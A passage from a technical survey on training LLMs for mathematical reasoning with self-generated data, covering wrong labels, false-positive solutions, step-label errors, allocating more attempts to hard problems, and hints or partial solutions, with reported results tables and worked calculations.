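| Zhu and Kang, mathematics | 100%, same kind | 8.5 to 10 points below clean labels |
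| Zhu and Kang, database queries | 62%, real annotation errors | 5.7 to 12.1 points below corrected labels |

The first two rows come from *Reinforcement Learning for Reasoning in Large Language Models with One Training Example* (2025), and the next three from Rahman, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *When Can LLMs Learn to Reason with Weak Supervision?*

Zhu and Kang dispute a more extreme claim from an earlier study, which reported that a model trained entirely on wrong labels came within 5% of one trained on correct labels. When they read 20 of those "wrong" labels, they found that eight were correct and the checker had rejected them by mistake. They had GPT-5 Pro list every valid answer to each problem, used a second model to find equivalents, and removed 16.4% of the labels. Training on the rest gave the much larger losses in the table.

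The remaining disagreement is partly due to different definitions of tolerance. Rahman and colleagues say Qwen tolerates 70% wrong labels because it still improved on the untrained model, while Zhu and Kang compare each result with training on clean labels. Qwen's mathematics models meet the first standard easily. In Zhu and Kang's experiments, rewarding answers just for being in the right format worked at least as well as training on entirely wrong labels, so part of the improvement doesn't require correct labels. The two studies are compatible at low error rates, since a loss of 1.5 points with 10% wrong labels is still fairly close to the clean result.

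The share of wrong training examples depends on both how many labels are wrong and how often the policy gives the same wrong answers. Suppose 60% of labels are wrong, and the policy solves problems with correct labels half the time. If the wrong labels are answers that it gives in only 1% of attempts, a filter keeps 0.6 wrong attempts for every 20 correct ones, so about 3% of the kept set is wrong. If they are common mistakes that it makes in 20% of attempts, the filter keeps 12 wrong attempts for every 20 correct ones, so about 38% of the kept set is wrong.

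This helps explain why random alterations did so little damage at 60%. Zhu and Kang's wrong labels were a model's own mistakes, and the model in training earned 149% more reward on them than on the correct labels. Training rewarded it for errors it already tended to make. Labels from another language model are more likely than misprints to reward such errors, because models often share mistakes.

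In reinforcement learning, however, rare matches can do harm. GRPO takes the difference between each attempt's reward and the group's average, then divides it by the standard deviation of the group's rewards, so a single success among 16 attempts counts 3.9 times as much as each of eight successes. When every label was a random number, Zhu and Kang's model ended up 6.7 to 27.8 points below its starting accuracy. The extra weight on lucky matches may have contributed to this, though Zhu and Kang did not test it. Fine-tuning on a filtered set does not give rare successes this extra weight.

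The outcome also depends on the model being trained. Using a judging model, Rahman and colleagues found that the reasoning in Llama's correct answers to mathematics problems often didn't support the final answer. Llama also learned wrong labels almost as fast as correct ones, as though it were memorising answers, which doesn't require valid reasoning.

### Tolerance for flawed reasoning

Flawed reasoning on correctly labelled problems does less direct harm than a wrong label. *Rate or Fate?* (2026) describes a noisy checker by two rates, one for accepting wrong solutions and one for rejecting correct ones, and asks whether learning collapses beyond some threshold. For one round of exact filtering, a short calculation gives a threshold. With a false rejection rate of *f*, the odds of a sound attempt change from *p*/(1 − *p*) to

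$$\frac{p}{1-p}\cdot\frac{1-f}{g}.$$

The odds improve whenever the checker accepts sound attempts more often than unsound ones, that is, when 1 − *f* is greater than *g*. With *g* = 0.02 and no false rejections, they rise fiftyfold. This is why the sound share in the earlier example rose from 1% to 34% even though most of the training examples were flawed. If the reference answer is wrong, the checker rejects every sound attempt, so *f* is 1 and the odds fall to zero.

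*Smaller, Weaker, Yet Better* (Bansal, Hosseini and colleagues, 2024) supports a similar conclusion. It compared fine-tuning data from two Gemma models with 9 and 27 billion parameters. With the same amount of computation, the smaller model could make three times as many attempts at each problem. On MATH, the solutions kept from the smaller model covered more problems and included more distinct solutions per problem, but human checks found a 7% higher false positive rate. These checks covered only 50 solutions per model, although an automatic check of 500 showed the same trend.

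Models trained on the smaller model's data nevertheless did better on MATH, with relative gains of 2% to 6%. A Gemini model then judged the trained models' reasoning and did not find more false positives from these models than from the others.

Wider coverage therefore outweighed a moderate increase in flawed reasoning. Bansal and colleagues had no flawless version of either dataset for comparison, so the experiment can't show how much the flaws hurt the trained models. Coverage no longer outweighed the errors when they removed the reference answers and kept every attempt. More than 65% of the Gemma solutions then had wrong final answers, and the larger model's data became slightly better for training. With unfiltered Gemini data, two of the three models did better when trained on five solutions per problem than on 35, which Bansal and colleagues attribute to the larger number of wrong solutions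 in the bigger set.

### How search passes errors on to single steps

Tree search can turn one false positive into many wrong labels, because pipelines such as ReST-MCTS label every step on an accepted path as good. If the reference answer is wrong, they label the steps that lead to it as good and the steps that lead to the true answer as bad.

A step can also get the wrong label when the reference answer is correct. A common method is to have a model continue from the step several times and count the step as good if any continuation reaches the reference answer. Some continuations notice an earlier error and correct it, and others reach the answer by luck. If this happens with probability *r*, a bad step passes with probability

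$$1-(1-r)^N$$

after *N* continuations. The table compares a bad step that recovers 10% of the time with a good step on a hard problem, from which the model finishes correctly 20% of the time.

| Continuations | Bad step passes | Good step passes |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | 20% |
| 8 | 57% | 83% |
| 32 | 97% | 99.9% |

Sampling more continuations keeps more good steps on hard problems from being rejected, but it also lets more bad steps pass. Tree search visits a bad step more often if it looks promising, which gives it more chances to pass.

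*SCAN* (Ding, Shi and colleagues, 2025) compared such labels with human ones on ProcessBench, a set of 3,400 solutions in which people had marked the first error. Each of four models generated eight continuations from every step. On problems that a model rarely solved, it often failed to reach the right answer from a correct step, so the labels placed the error too early. Labels from a strong Qwen model also placed the error too late, mostly on problems it usually solved, because it could repair a mistake and still reach the right answer. Overall, the labels were most accurate on problems that were easy for the model.

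A stronger model can therefore be worse at exposing errors, because it recovers from more of them. *Towards Robust Process Reward Modeling via Noise-aware Learning* (2026) also reports that step labels depend heavily on the model that generates the continuations, and that self-correction makes bad steps look good. Length limits can make good early steps look bad. In *RREDCoT* (2026), cutting continuations short removed many that would have reached the right answer. Longer continuations take a lot of compute, and estimating step values for only 30 AIME problems took 100 GPU-hours.

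Errors in the labels carry over to models trained on them. In *The Lessons of Developing Process Reward Models in Mathematical Reasoning*, Zhang, Zheng and colleagues (2025) trained models to find the first error in a solution, using labels from continuations, a judging model and people. The scores below combine accuracy on faulty and sound solutions. OlympiadBench and Omni-MATH contain the hardest problems.

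| Source of step labels | Training solutions | GSM8K | MATH | OlympiadBench | Omni-MATH | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Eight continuations | 860,000 | 74.0 | 47.3 | 19.4 | 19.8 | 40.1 |
| Judging model | 860,000 | 60.9 | 49.5 | 39.4 | 36.1 | 46.5 |
| People | 264,000 | 68.2 | 62.6 | 50.7 | 44.3 | 56.5 |

Labels from continuations gave the best result on grade-school problems and the worst on all the others. On Omni-MATH, the model trained on them found the first error in only 12.1% of faulty solutions and wrongly reported errors in 45.6% of sound ones. The human labels covered different solutions, so part of their advantage may come from the solutions rather than the labelling. The other two methods labelled the same solutions but agreed on where the error was in only about 40% of cases.

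The ranking reversed when Zhang and colleagues used these models to choose the best of eight answers. Continuation labels gave the highest average accuracy, 65.9%, compared with 64.9% for human labels. The two tests measure different abilities. Continuation labels reflect a step's value, which is useful for choosing answers but doesn't show whether the step is correct, because a faulty step can have a high value if the model usually recovers.

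*Training Data Efficiency in Multimodal Process Reward Models* (2026) uses a binomial model to show that a step's "good" label is least reliable when few of its continuations succeeded. If the two steps in the earlier example are equally common, 53% of steps with exactly one success in eight are bad, compared with 9% of those with four. But Zhang and colleagues got the same average score on ProcessBench, 40.2, whether they trained on the proportion of successes or on a simple good or bad label.

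Requiring more successes removes most of the bad steps, but it also removes most of the good steps on hard problems. If a step needs four successful continuations out of eight, the bad step's chance of passing drops from 57% to 0.5%, and the good step's chance drops from 83% to 6%. A good step on an easy problem, from which the model finishes correctly 90% of the time, still passes almost every time.

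## Giving hard problems more attempts

Easy problems fill the kept set because every problem gets the same number of attempts. The most direct remedy is to fix the number of solutions instead and let the number of attempts vary. The procedure has four steps:

1. Estimate each problem's difficulty, usually from the share of early attempts that fail.
2. Set a target number of accepted solutions for each problem.
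3. Sample attempts until the problem reaches its target.
4. If it reaches a cap on attempts first, stop and keep the solutions found so far.

Collecting *K* correct solutions to a problem with success rate *p* takes *K*/*p* attempts on average. In the three-band example, with success rates of 0.9, 0.3 and 0.01, forty solutions take about 44 attempts at an easy problem, 133 at a medium one and 4,000 at a hard one. The hard band uses 96% of the computation. A cap of 1,000 attempts per problem would cut the hard band's computation by three quarters and leave each hard problem with about ten solutions.

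### Two rules for setting the target

For DART-Math, Tong and colleagues tried two targets for the number of correct solutions per problem. The *Uniform* rule removes the usual skew toward easy problems by collecting 40 solutions to every problem. The *Prop2Diff* rule deliberately reverses the skew by making the number proportional to the failure rate, up to 192 for the hardest problems. In the three-band example, Prop2Diff would require about 19 solutions to an easy problem, 134 to a medium one and 190 to a hard one.

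DeepSeekMath-7B-RL generated all the solutions to the MATH and GSM8K training problems, and difficulty was estimated from its failures. Prop2Diff collected an average of 107 solutions per Level 5 MATH problem, 14 per Level 1 MATH problem and 8 per GSM8K problem. It covered 99.1% of Level 5 problems, compared with 62.9% for ordinary sampling from the same model.

Tong and colleagues then fine-tuned four models on each dataset and on a third, ordinary dataset that gave every problem the same number of attempts. Each of the three datasets had about 590,000 examples. Each cell below gives percentage accuracy after training on the ordinary, Uniform and Prop2Diff data, in that order.

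| Model | MATH | GSM8K | Average of six benchmarks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama3-8B | 39.7, 45.3, 46.6 | 81.7, 82.5, 81.1 | 35.2, 38.7, 39.7 |
| Mistral-7B | 38.7, 43.5, 45.5 | 82.3, 82.6, 81.1 | 34.3, 37.4, 38.8 |
| DeepSeekMath-7B | 53.0, 52.9, 53.6 | 88.2, 88.2, 86.8 | 48.3, 49.2, 49.4 |
| Llama3-70B | 53.1, 54.9, 56.1 | 90.3, 90.4, 89.6 | 48.5, 49.1, 49.3 |

The two weaker general-purpose models gained almost seven points on MATH from Prop2Diff, and Uniform alone produced most of that gain. The stronger models gained only about one point on average, and most of DeepSeekMath-7B's gain came from a five-point rise in accuracy on one benchmark, TheoremQA. Tong and colleagues suggest that pretraining had already given these models most of what they could learn from the MATH and GSM8K problems, so new problems would help them more than new solutions.

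GSM8K accuracy fell by 0.6 to 1.4 points under Prop2Diff for every model, but held steady or rose slightly under Uniform. This is consistent with Prop2Diff keeping few GSM8K solutions.

The comparison holds the problems, the solution writer and the number of training examples constant, so it is good evidence that the mix matters. However, the two DART-Math datasets needed far more sampling attempts. The comparison also doesn't test self-training, because a specialised model wrote the solutions for the others to learn from, and a weaker policy working alone would solve fewer of the hard problems.

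### Whether one solution is enough

Raising coverage alone would take much less compute than collecting forty solutions to every problem. To test whether it would be enough, Tong and colleagues took the ordinary dataset and made sure every problem had at least one solution. This did little for accuracy on MATH. They conclude that hard problems need more examples than easy ones.

Prop2Diff can leave easy problems without any solutions when the dataset is small. Guaranteeing one solution for each of these problems raised GSM8K accuracy by about eight points.

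The result on hard problems may have another explanation. A hard problem with one solution carries little weight in training when an easy problem has dozens. Repeating that one solution forty times would show whether the model needs different solutions or only more weight on the problem. Guo and colleagues' vision-language models improved when repeated solutions gave every solved problem equal weight, so weight probably accounts for part of the effect.

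### What the extra attempts cost

Tong and colleagues sampled about 150 million attempts, roughly 10,000 per problem, which took about 160 days on one NVIDIA A100 GPU. Fine-tuning Mistral-7B on one of the finished datasets took about three GPU-days, so producing the data used more than fifty times as much GPU time as one training run.

Much of the sampling went to the last few problems to reach their targets. With a cap of 2,048 attempts per problem, over 90% of problems reach the Uniform target after about 5 million total attempts. Prop2Diff needs a cap of at least 8,000 and more than 15 million attempts to reach the same percentage. At the speed Tong and colleagues report, 5 million attempts take about 6 GPU-days and 15 million take about 18. They sampled more than this so that over 95% of problems would reach their targets, but they suspect that 85% or 90% would have worked nearly as well.

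They also point out that the attempts need to be generated only once, because other developers can reuse the dataset. Expert iteration doesn't have this advantage, since every round needs new attempts from the updated policy.

### Capping the number of solutions

Another fix, which takes less compute, is to discard surplus solutions to easy problems. For Goedel-Prover, Lin and colleagues made 16 attempts at every formal statement in each round and kept one proof per solved statement, chosen at random. Generating the attempts for 1.78 million statements took 384 GPU-hours per round, and checking them in Lean took 80,000 CPU-hours.

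After eight rounds, the prover solved 57.6% of miniF2F with 32 attempts per theorem, compared with 50.0% for the earlier prover that supplied the first proofs. Lin and colleagues did not train a version on all the proofs, so the effect of the cap alone is unknown.

A second wording might help with a theorem that has no accepted proof, which a cap can't do. Most problems in the Goedel-Prover dataset have two formal versions, each written by a different translation model. The prover solved one version of a problem about even functions in 14 of 16 attempts and the other version in none. On a problem about logarithms, it failed all 16 attempts at one version and solved the other five times. So a low success rate can reflect a problem's wording as well as its mathematical difficulty. The prover scored 57.6% on miniF2F when trained on both versions, compared with 56.5% and 56.2% when trained on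 either translator's versions alone.

Developers can also combine a cap with extra attempts at unsolved problems. Tong and colleagues built a simplified copy of ToRA, an earlier pipeline of this kind, which kept an average of 5.0 solutions per Level 1 problem and 3.8 per Level 5 problem. They describe this set as still biased towards easy problems, but the bias is small compared with that in ordinary kept sets.

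Liu, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Dual-Phase LLM Reasoning*, use a staged version. Every problem gets 2 attempts, those still unsolved get 10 more, and those that remain get another 100. Ignoring false positives, this would produce the following in the three-band example:

| Success rate | Attempts made | Solutions kept | Coverage |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 210 | 189 | about 100% |
| 0.3 | 828 | 248 | about 100% |
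| 0.01 | 10,044 | 100 | 68% |

The hard band's share of the kept set rises from 1% to 19%, with less than five times the original 2,400 attempts. Liu and colleagues' own results were less impressive, as adding the resampled solutions to their training data raised accuracy on MATH-500 from 75.4% to 76.0% but lowered it on AIME 2024 from 16.7% to 13.3%, a drop of about one problem. They had no comparison dataset with equal attempts at every problem, so these changes don't isolate the effect of the staging.

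### Adjusting the attempts over several rounds

A policy's success rates change as it trains, so repeated self-training needs new difficulty estimates. In *DAST*, Xue, Zhu and colleagues (2025) sorted problems into four difficulty levels in each of three rounds and multiplied the number of attempts at the harder levels. They trained Llama-3.1-8B on its own solutions and the original human-written ones. The method beat the ordinary self-training baselines, including ReST-EM, with the same amount of data or less.

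A balanced mix worked better than one with a larger share of hard problems. In DART-Math, by contrast, Prop2Diff had the higher average on all four models. Xue and colleagues suggest that too many hard examples make the model worse at simple ones. Lower-quality solutions may also be a cause, since Llama was learning from its own attempts at hard problems rather than a specialist's.

Xue and colleagues also tried to make solutions to hard problems longer by prompting the model with longer worked examples. Increasing the number of solutions helped more, and they think this is because the model's long solutions were often poor.

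Other methods give the extra attempts to problems of intermediate difficulty. Xiong, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *HS-STaR*, sorted problems by how often a 3-billion-parameter Qwen model solved them in 100 attempts. Training only on problems the model solved less than 12.5% of the time, or only on those it solved more than 87.5% of the time, gave much worse results than training on all the problems. Training only on the problems in between gave slightly better results than training on all of them, and using the whole sampling budget on these intermediate problems improved results further.

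Since 100 attempts per problem takes too much compute in practice, HS-STaR makes three and uses the remaining attempts, an average of five across all problems, on those that look intermediate in difficulty. It excludes a problem if all three attempts fail and a process reward model also gives their reasoning low scores. In the three-band example, if three failures were enough to exclude a problem, 97 of the 100 hard problems would get no further attempts, and about 93 problems, mostly medium ones, would get 16 more each. With the same total number of attempts, HS-STaR's average accuracy was 1.4 to 2.2 points higher than that of the best alternative on three models.

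The training method partly explains why the hardest problems were so unhelpful. Xiong and colleagues used direct preference optimization, which trains on pairs of one correct and one incorrect solution. If every attempt at a problem fails, the problem yields no pairs, no matter how many attempts the model makes.

Koh, Oh and colleagues (2025) found in *AdaSTaR* that the ordinary imbalance between easy and hard problems also persists. Over ten rounds of STaR on a set of science questions, the model trained on hard questions once or twice and on easy ones 10 to 13 times. Across six datasets, 72% of the problems in the least-trained quarter were still in that quarter three rounds later.

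Their method queues problems by how long ago it last attempted them, oldest first, and breaks ties in favor of those solved least often. To adjust for the model's strength, it keeps many just-attempted problems near the front while training accuracy is low, so easier ones come up again sooner. As accuracy rises, it repeats fewer problems this way. Keeping these records takes almost no extra computation, because they come from attempts the pipeline makes anyway.

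The full method averaged 77.8% over the six datasets, compared with 75.9% for ordinary STaR that continues training the same model. Without the adjustment for model strength, the average fell to 68.3%, even though training was spread more evenly over the problems. This fall is weaker evidence against balancing than it appears, because nearly all of it comes from CLadder, a set of yes-or-no questions about cause and effect, where accuracy dropped from 94.2% to 52.4%. On the other five datasets, the average fell by only 0.7 points.

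Several other methods also scored about 53% on CLadder, close to chance, while some scored above 90%. Training on this dataset seems either to succeed or to fail almost completely. Koh and colleagues used a single random seed throughout, so one unlucky run could explain most of the drop.

### Allocating attempts during reinforcement learning

Since GRPO learns only from groups of attempts with mixed results, recent methods for reinforcement learning try to predict which problems will produce them.

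Nguyen, Nguyen and colleagues (2026), in *Adaptive Rollout Allocation for Online Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards*, predict each problem's success rate from recent attempts and then divide a fixed budget so that the model's updates are as little affected by chance as possible. A simplified calculation shows where such a rule sends attempts. The average reward over *n* attempts has variance *p*(1 − *p*)/*n*, and for a fixed total, the sum of these variances is smallest when

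$$n \propto \sqrt{p(1-p)}.$$

With an average of eight attempts per problem, the three bands would get about 8, 13 and 3. The hard problems would get fewer attempts than under an equal split, whereas DART-Math gives them more.

The method in *Early Verdicts, Better Budgets* (2026) moves attempts in the same direction. It samples a few attempts at each problem, abandons the problem if the full set of attempts looks likely to be all correct or all wrong, and uses the remaining attempts on new problems.

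*Where to Spend Rollouts* (2026) describes a method that is more favourable to hard problems. It also begins with a few attempts at every problem, then gives the rest of the budget to those where more attempts are most likely to help, allowing for diminishing returns. Suppose the goal were simply coverage. If each attempt succeeds with probability *p*, then after *n* attempts, one more raises the chance of having solved the problem by *p*(1 − *p*)ⁿ. After five attempts, that is 5.0 percentage points for a medium problem and 1.0 for a hard one. After ten attempts at each, one more adds slightly more for the hard problem, so a large enough budget would eventually go mainly to the hard band.

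All these methods depend on noisy estimates from small samples. In *Rethinking the Sampling Criteria in Reinforcement Learning for LLM Reasoning*, Kong, Guo and colleagues found that success rates for individual problems fluctuated considerably during training. Choosing problems more often when their latest success rate was low improved average accuracy by only 0.57 points over random choice.

Kong and colleagues instead averaged each problem's results over its whole history and compared that average with the result expected from the model's current ability. They then filled half of each batch with problems slightly above that ability and half with problems slightly below it. Average accuracy reached 45.89%, compared with 44.09% when problems were chosen at random.

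These results are compatible with DART-Math. GRPO can use a problem only if some attempts in a small group succeed, whereas a fine-tuning pipeline can make thousands of attempts and keep the few that pass. The extra attempts bring hard problems into the training data, but also many more answers that pass by luck.

### How equal numbers raise contamination

Suppose, as before, that an unsound attempt reaches the reference answer with probability *g* = 0.02. Extra attempts don't change the contaminated share for any one problem, but equalising gives more weight to the problems whose solutions were already worst. With eight attempts per problem, 2.9% of the whole kept set was contaminated. Collecting forty accepted solutions to every problem gives this:

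| Success rate | Attempts per problem | Accepted solutions in the band | Unsound among them |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 44 | 4,000 | 9 (0.2%) |
| 0.3 | 127 | 4,000 | 178 (4.5%) |
| 0.01 | 1,342 | 4,000 | 2,658 (66%) |

Unsound solutions rise to 24% of the whole set, and 93% of them belong to the hard band. False positives also make the target appear to need fewer attempts than it does. Collecting forty sound solutions to a hard problem would take 4,000 attempts, but the filter accepts forty solutions after about 1,342 attempts, and only 13 of the forty are sound.

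The size of the effect depends on the rule and on *g*. The next table also uses *g* = 0.001, close to the rough estimate from the 2022 study of MATH answers:

| Rule | Contaminated share, *g* = 0.02 | Contaminated share, *g* = 0.001 |
|---|---|---|
| Eight attempts, keep all accepted | 2.9% | 0.1% |
| Eight attempts, keep one per solved problem | 8.7% | 0.5% |
| Forty accepted solutions per problem | 24% | 3.1% |
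| Accepted solutions in proportion to failure rate | 39% | 5.1% |

A cap of one solution raises contamination less than the other two rules because it adds no solutions for problems that eight attempts failed to solve. This form of contamination doesn't arise for Goedel-Prover, since Lean rejects unsound proofs of the formal statement.

The calculation assumes that *g* is the same for every problem, that attempts are independent, that all reference answers are correct and that every problem reaches its target. It also assumes that a third of the problems have a success rate of 1%. If only a tenth of the problems were in that band and the rest were split equally between the other two, forty solutions per problem would give about 9% contamination at *g* = 0.02. A cap on attempts would also lower contamination, because the hardest problems would fall short of their targets.

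Extra attempts do more harm when some reference answers are wrong, because the affected problems look hard and every accepted solution to them is wrong. Suppose 30 of 1,000 problems have a wrong reference answer, and the policy produces that answer in 1% of attempts but solves the other problems half the time. With eight attempts per problem, the mislabelled problems supply 0.06% of the kept set. If sampling instead continues until every problem has forty accepted solutions, they supply 3%. The Prop2Diff rule raises that to nearly 6%, because it treats them as the most difficult problems in the dataset.

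More contamination doesn't necessarily make the trained model worse, because equalising also increases the number of sound solutions to hard problems, from 8 to about 1,342 in the example. DART-Math's gains suggest that the benefit can outweigh the harm, but Tong and colleagues judged solutions only by their final answers, so they can't tell how many of the 590,000 had flawed reasoning.

Koh and colleagues come closest to measuring the effect. They had GPT-4o check 100 kept solutions from ordinary STaR and 100 from the version of their method that doesn't adjust for model strength. Favouring harder problems increased false positives by an average of 9% across four datasets. In one false positive, the model read "6 houses on a block" as six blocks, divided 24 pieces of mail by six and still got the right answer.

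The increase agrees with the calculation in direction, but its size is uncertain. Koh and colleagues don't make clear whether the 9% is relative or in percentage points, and with samples this small, a relative increase of 9% could easily be chance. GPT-4o is also an unreliable judge of flawed reasoning, as Wang and colleagues found. A direct test would draw equalised and ordinary datasets of the same size from one pool of attempts and have people check the reasoning in both, but no such test appears to exist.

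## Helping the search with hints and partial solutions

More attempts don't help with a problem that the policy almost never solves. If the success rate is one in a million, 8,000 attempts have less than a 1% chance of producing a sound solution. If unsound attempts pass the check at a rate of *g* = 0.001, about eight of them would pass, so the problem would probably enter the training data with only flawed solutions.

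Making the attempts more random doesn't reliably help either. When Zelikman and colleagues tried this for STaR, more attempts reached the right answer through wrong reasoning, and the trained models got worse. When Qu, Setlur and colleagues (2026) rewarded randomness during reinforcement learning in *POPE*, the model solved about as few hard problems as before, and its output became uncontrollably random.

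Guidance raises the success rate. The probability of a complete solution is the product of the probabilities of its parts. If the policy finds the first half of a solution 1% of the time, and then completes the second half 1% of the time, it needs 10,000 attempts on average to succeed. Supplying the first half cuts this to 100. *QuestA* (2025), a method that adds partial solutions to the prompt during reinforcement learning, includes a proof that a suitable hint can similarly reduce the number of samples needed to roughly the square root of the original number.

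### Four kinds of guidance

After tracing the plateau in self-training to missing hard problems, Ding and colleagues developed a remedy called Guided Self-Improvement. Each round starts with eight ordinary attempts at each of 10,000 mathematics problems. A problem that the model solves in fewer than half of them gets up to eight more attempts with help. They tested four kinds of help separately:

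- The model sees the reference answer along with the question.
- The model sees a full worked solution and writes its own version.
- A stronger model, Llama3-70B-Instruct, compares the failed attempt with the reference solution and explains the mistake. The original model then revises its attempt.
- The model continues from the opening steps of the reference solution, and gets more of them as its failures add up. Ding and colleagues call this *state reset*.

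One of their examples of state reset is a word problem from GSM8K. A wife saves $100 a week and her husband saves $225 a month. After four months, they spend half their savings on shares at $50 each, and the question is how many they can buy. The reference solution has four steps:

1. The wife saves 4 × $100 = $400 a month.
2. Together they save $400 + $225 = $625 a month.
3. In four months they save $2,500.
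4. Half of that is $1,250, which buys 25 shares.

The model receives step 1 and continues by itself. It multiplies each person's monthly savings by four, which gives $1,600 and $900, adds them to get $2,500, and reaches 25 shares. The checker accepts this. If the attempt had failed, a later one would have started further along in the solution.

The model solves the problem differently from the reference solution, so the training data gains a second method. The model also calls the $1,600 and $900 savings "monthly" when they cover four months, and this small error enters the training data too because the checker can't detect it.

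The table gives average percentage accuracy for Llama3-8B. The held-in tests come from the three datasets that supplied the training problems, and the held-out tests come from three others.

| Method | Samples | Coverage | Held-in | Held-out |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning on human-written solutions | none | – | 37.27 | 38.68 |
| Self-improvement, 8 attempts | 240,000 | 68.6% | 36.87 | 39.09 |
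| Up to 64 unguided attempts on hard problems | 850,000 | 86.4% | 38.16 | 38.30 |
| Up to 128 unguided attempts on hard problems | 1,260,000 | 88.7% | 37.55 | 39.32 |
| Answer given | 310,000 | 98.5% | 38.71 | 40.15 |
| Worked solution given | 290,000 | 99.8% | 39.14 | 41.08 |
| Feedback from a stronger model | 310,000 | 97.3% | 39.34 | 41.12 |
| State reset | 320,000 | 90.2% | 41.64 | 41.33 |

Plain self-improvement scored slightly below ordinary fine-tuning on the held-in tests. State reset scored 4.1 points higher than 128 unguided attempts, with about a quarter of the samples and nearly the same coverage. Giving the model the answer raised coverage to 98.5% but improved accuracy much less, so coverage alone doesn't measure the quality of the training data.

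The pattern was the same for the other three models. Giving the answer covered at least 98% of the problems for each, but the held-in score was slightly below that of the best unguided run. State reset had the lowest coverage of the four kinds of help on every model, but the highest held-in score on three models and the second highest on the fourth.

Part of state reset's advantage may come from the human-written steps themselves. Ding and colleagues had found that adding human solutions for unsolved problems improves self-training. The main comparison doesn't include this baseline, so it can't show how much the model's own continuations contributed.

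### Why showing the answer can spoil the solution

Hints can cause a model to skip steps. In another of Ding and colleagues' examples, Kathryn earns $5,000 a month, and the problem asks what remains after her expenses. The reference solution calculates $2,400 for food and travel and $600 for her half of the rent, for a total of $3,000. With that solution in its prompt, the model wrote that her expenses were $3,000 and subtracted. Its answer was right, but a model trained on this example learns to state a figure without working it out. Of the four kinds of help, giving the worked solution led to the most skipped steps.

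When the prompt contains only the answer, the model can also write faulty reasoning and then copy the answer at the end, so this hint raises *g* as well as *p* in the earlier formula. On a hard problem with *p* = 0.01 and *g* = 0.02, 66% of accepted attempts are unsound. If opening steps raise *p* to 0.2 and leave *g* unchanged, the unsound share falls to 7%. If showing the answer also raises *p* to 0.2 but makes 90% of unsound attempts end in the right answer, the share rises to 78%. Ding and colleagues did not measure these rates. A long partial solution could raise *g* too, since it leaves fewer steps in which to go wrong.

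Showing the model the answer as a hint goes back to STaR, where Zelikman and colleagues called it *rationalisation*. They then deleted the hint from the training example, so the model appeared to have solved the problem without help. On CommonsenseQA, rationalisation raised the share of training questions used from 69.7% to 86.7%, and accuracy from 68.8% to 72.5%. On GSM8K, accuracy rose only from 10.1% to 10.7%, even with ten extra rounds. Rationalisation supplied just 0.5% of the GSM8K training problems, so it could have had little effect either way.

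In *Answer-Conditioned Chains of Thought Degrade Verifiable-Reasoning Distillation in Large Language Models*, Lee, Lee and colleagues (2026) isolate the harm with an experiment. They had Qwen3-8B solve 935 mathematics problems in two ways, first seeing only the problem, then also seeing the answer and being asked for reasoning that arrives at it. They kept only correct solutions and fine-tuned a copy of the model on each set.

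The copy trained on unaided solutions scored 95.1% on MATH-500, about the same as the original model. The copy trained on solutions written to reach a known answer scored 78.9%. On AIME problems, the scores were 71.7% and 44.4%. Solution length doesn't explain the gap, because a copy trained on unaided solutions cut to the same length scored 95.0%.

The instruction lowered the score more than seeing the answer did. When Lee and colleagues showed the model the answer but told it to derive it first, the score after training was 90.7%. Two more neutral instructions brought the score within about a point of the unaided version. Solutions that stated the answer in the first fifth of the reasoning were the most harmful, but training on the others still lowered the score by 8.6 points. The trained model also learned to state an answer early, and it more often ran out of space before finishing.

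Lee and colleagues found no loss on multiple-choice tests, where the model doesn't have to derive an answer. This may be why rationalisation did no visible harm on CommonsenseQA. They also compared an aided and an unaided solution to the same problem, but when the policy can't solve a problem unaided, the choice is between a rationalised solution and none.

Prompting alone may not stop a model from relying on an answer it has been given. *Cybersecurity Detection Classification with Reasoning-enabled Language Models* (2026) gave a model the answers to questions it had got wrong and asked it to explain them. The model often justified an answer by saying it had been provided, so the paper used a stricter prompt and had a judging model discard explanations that didn't read like independent analysis. But a solution can read like independent analysis and still depend on the answer. *Measuring and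 Mitigating Post-Hoc Rationalization in Reverse Chain-of-Thought Generation* (2026) reports that telling a model to avoid the answer makes its wording less similar to the answer but strengthens the answer's influence on what it writes, because the model has to keep track of what to avoid.

### Explanations in reinforcement learning

Rationalised solutions look more useful when the model would otherwise have no correct solution. *ExPO* (Zhou, Li and colleagues, 2025) had models explain known answers and used the explanations in two training methods. In direct preference optimization, the explanation is the preferred solution and the model's unaided attempt is the rejected one. In GRPO, an extra term raises the probability of the explanation given only the question, so a problem still contributes to training when every attempt fails.

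They measured how many MATH test problems Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct solved at least once in four attempts:

| Training | Level 4 | Level 5 |
|---|---|---|
| GRPO | 39% | 2% |
| GRPO with human-written solutions | 65% | 12% |
| GRPO with the model's own explanations | 76% | 23% |

The untrained model solved only 9% of the Level 5 problems, even with 128 attempts at each. Zhou and colleagues think human solutions helped less because the model would rarely write anything like them. With direct preference optimization, explanations beat human solutions in seven of eight comparisons. The exception was LLaMA-3.2-3B on MATH, where human solutions scored 53.6% and explanations 50.2% when the model regenerated its explanations during training.

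Zhou and colleagues also give a short proof that explanations should help. Let *X* be the probability that the model gives the reference answer after a particular piece of reasoning. If knowing the answer changes the model's choice of reasoning exactly as Bayes' rule prescribes, each piece gains weight in proportion to *X*. The average of *X* then becomes

$$\frac{\mathbb{E}[X^2]}{\mathbb{E}[X]} \ge \mathbb{E}[X].$$

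This ratio also described the shift towards easy problems. The proof has two gaps in practice. A model with the answer in its prompt doesn't follow Bayes' rule exactly, and invalid reasoning can have a high *X*, because *X* only measures whether the reasoning leads to the answer. For example, *X* is close to 1 when the answer appears in the first line of the reasoning, and Lee and colleagues found such solutions to be the most harmful.

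The two sets of results are compatible. Lee and colleagues started with a model that already scored 95% and compared rationalised solutions with unaided correct ones. Zhou and colleagues started with weaker models on problems those models rarely solved. They also kept training on the models' unaided attempts, which may limit the habit of stating answers early.

### Starting reinforcement learning partway through a solution

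Several methods from 2026 give the model the opening of a solution, or *prefix*, to make hard problems solvable during reinforcement learning. The model writes the rest and is trained only on the part it wrote. It therefore doesn't learn to imitate the prefix, whereas fine-tuning on the whole solution would teach it to imitate both parts.

For POPE, Qu and colleagues took problems that Qwen3-4B-Instruct had failed in all 128 attempts. For each problem, they tried human-written prefixes of increasing length and chose the shortest one from which the model succeeded at least once. Half of the training problems had these prefixes. The table shows how often each version of the model then solved the hard training problems without help.

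| Training | One attempt | At least once in 16 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.6% | 7.4% |
| Fine-tuning on full human solutions | 2.0% | 12.4% |
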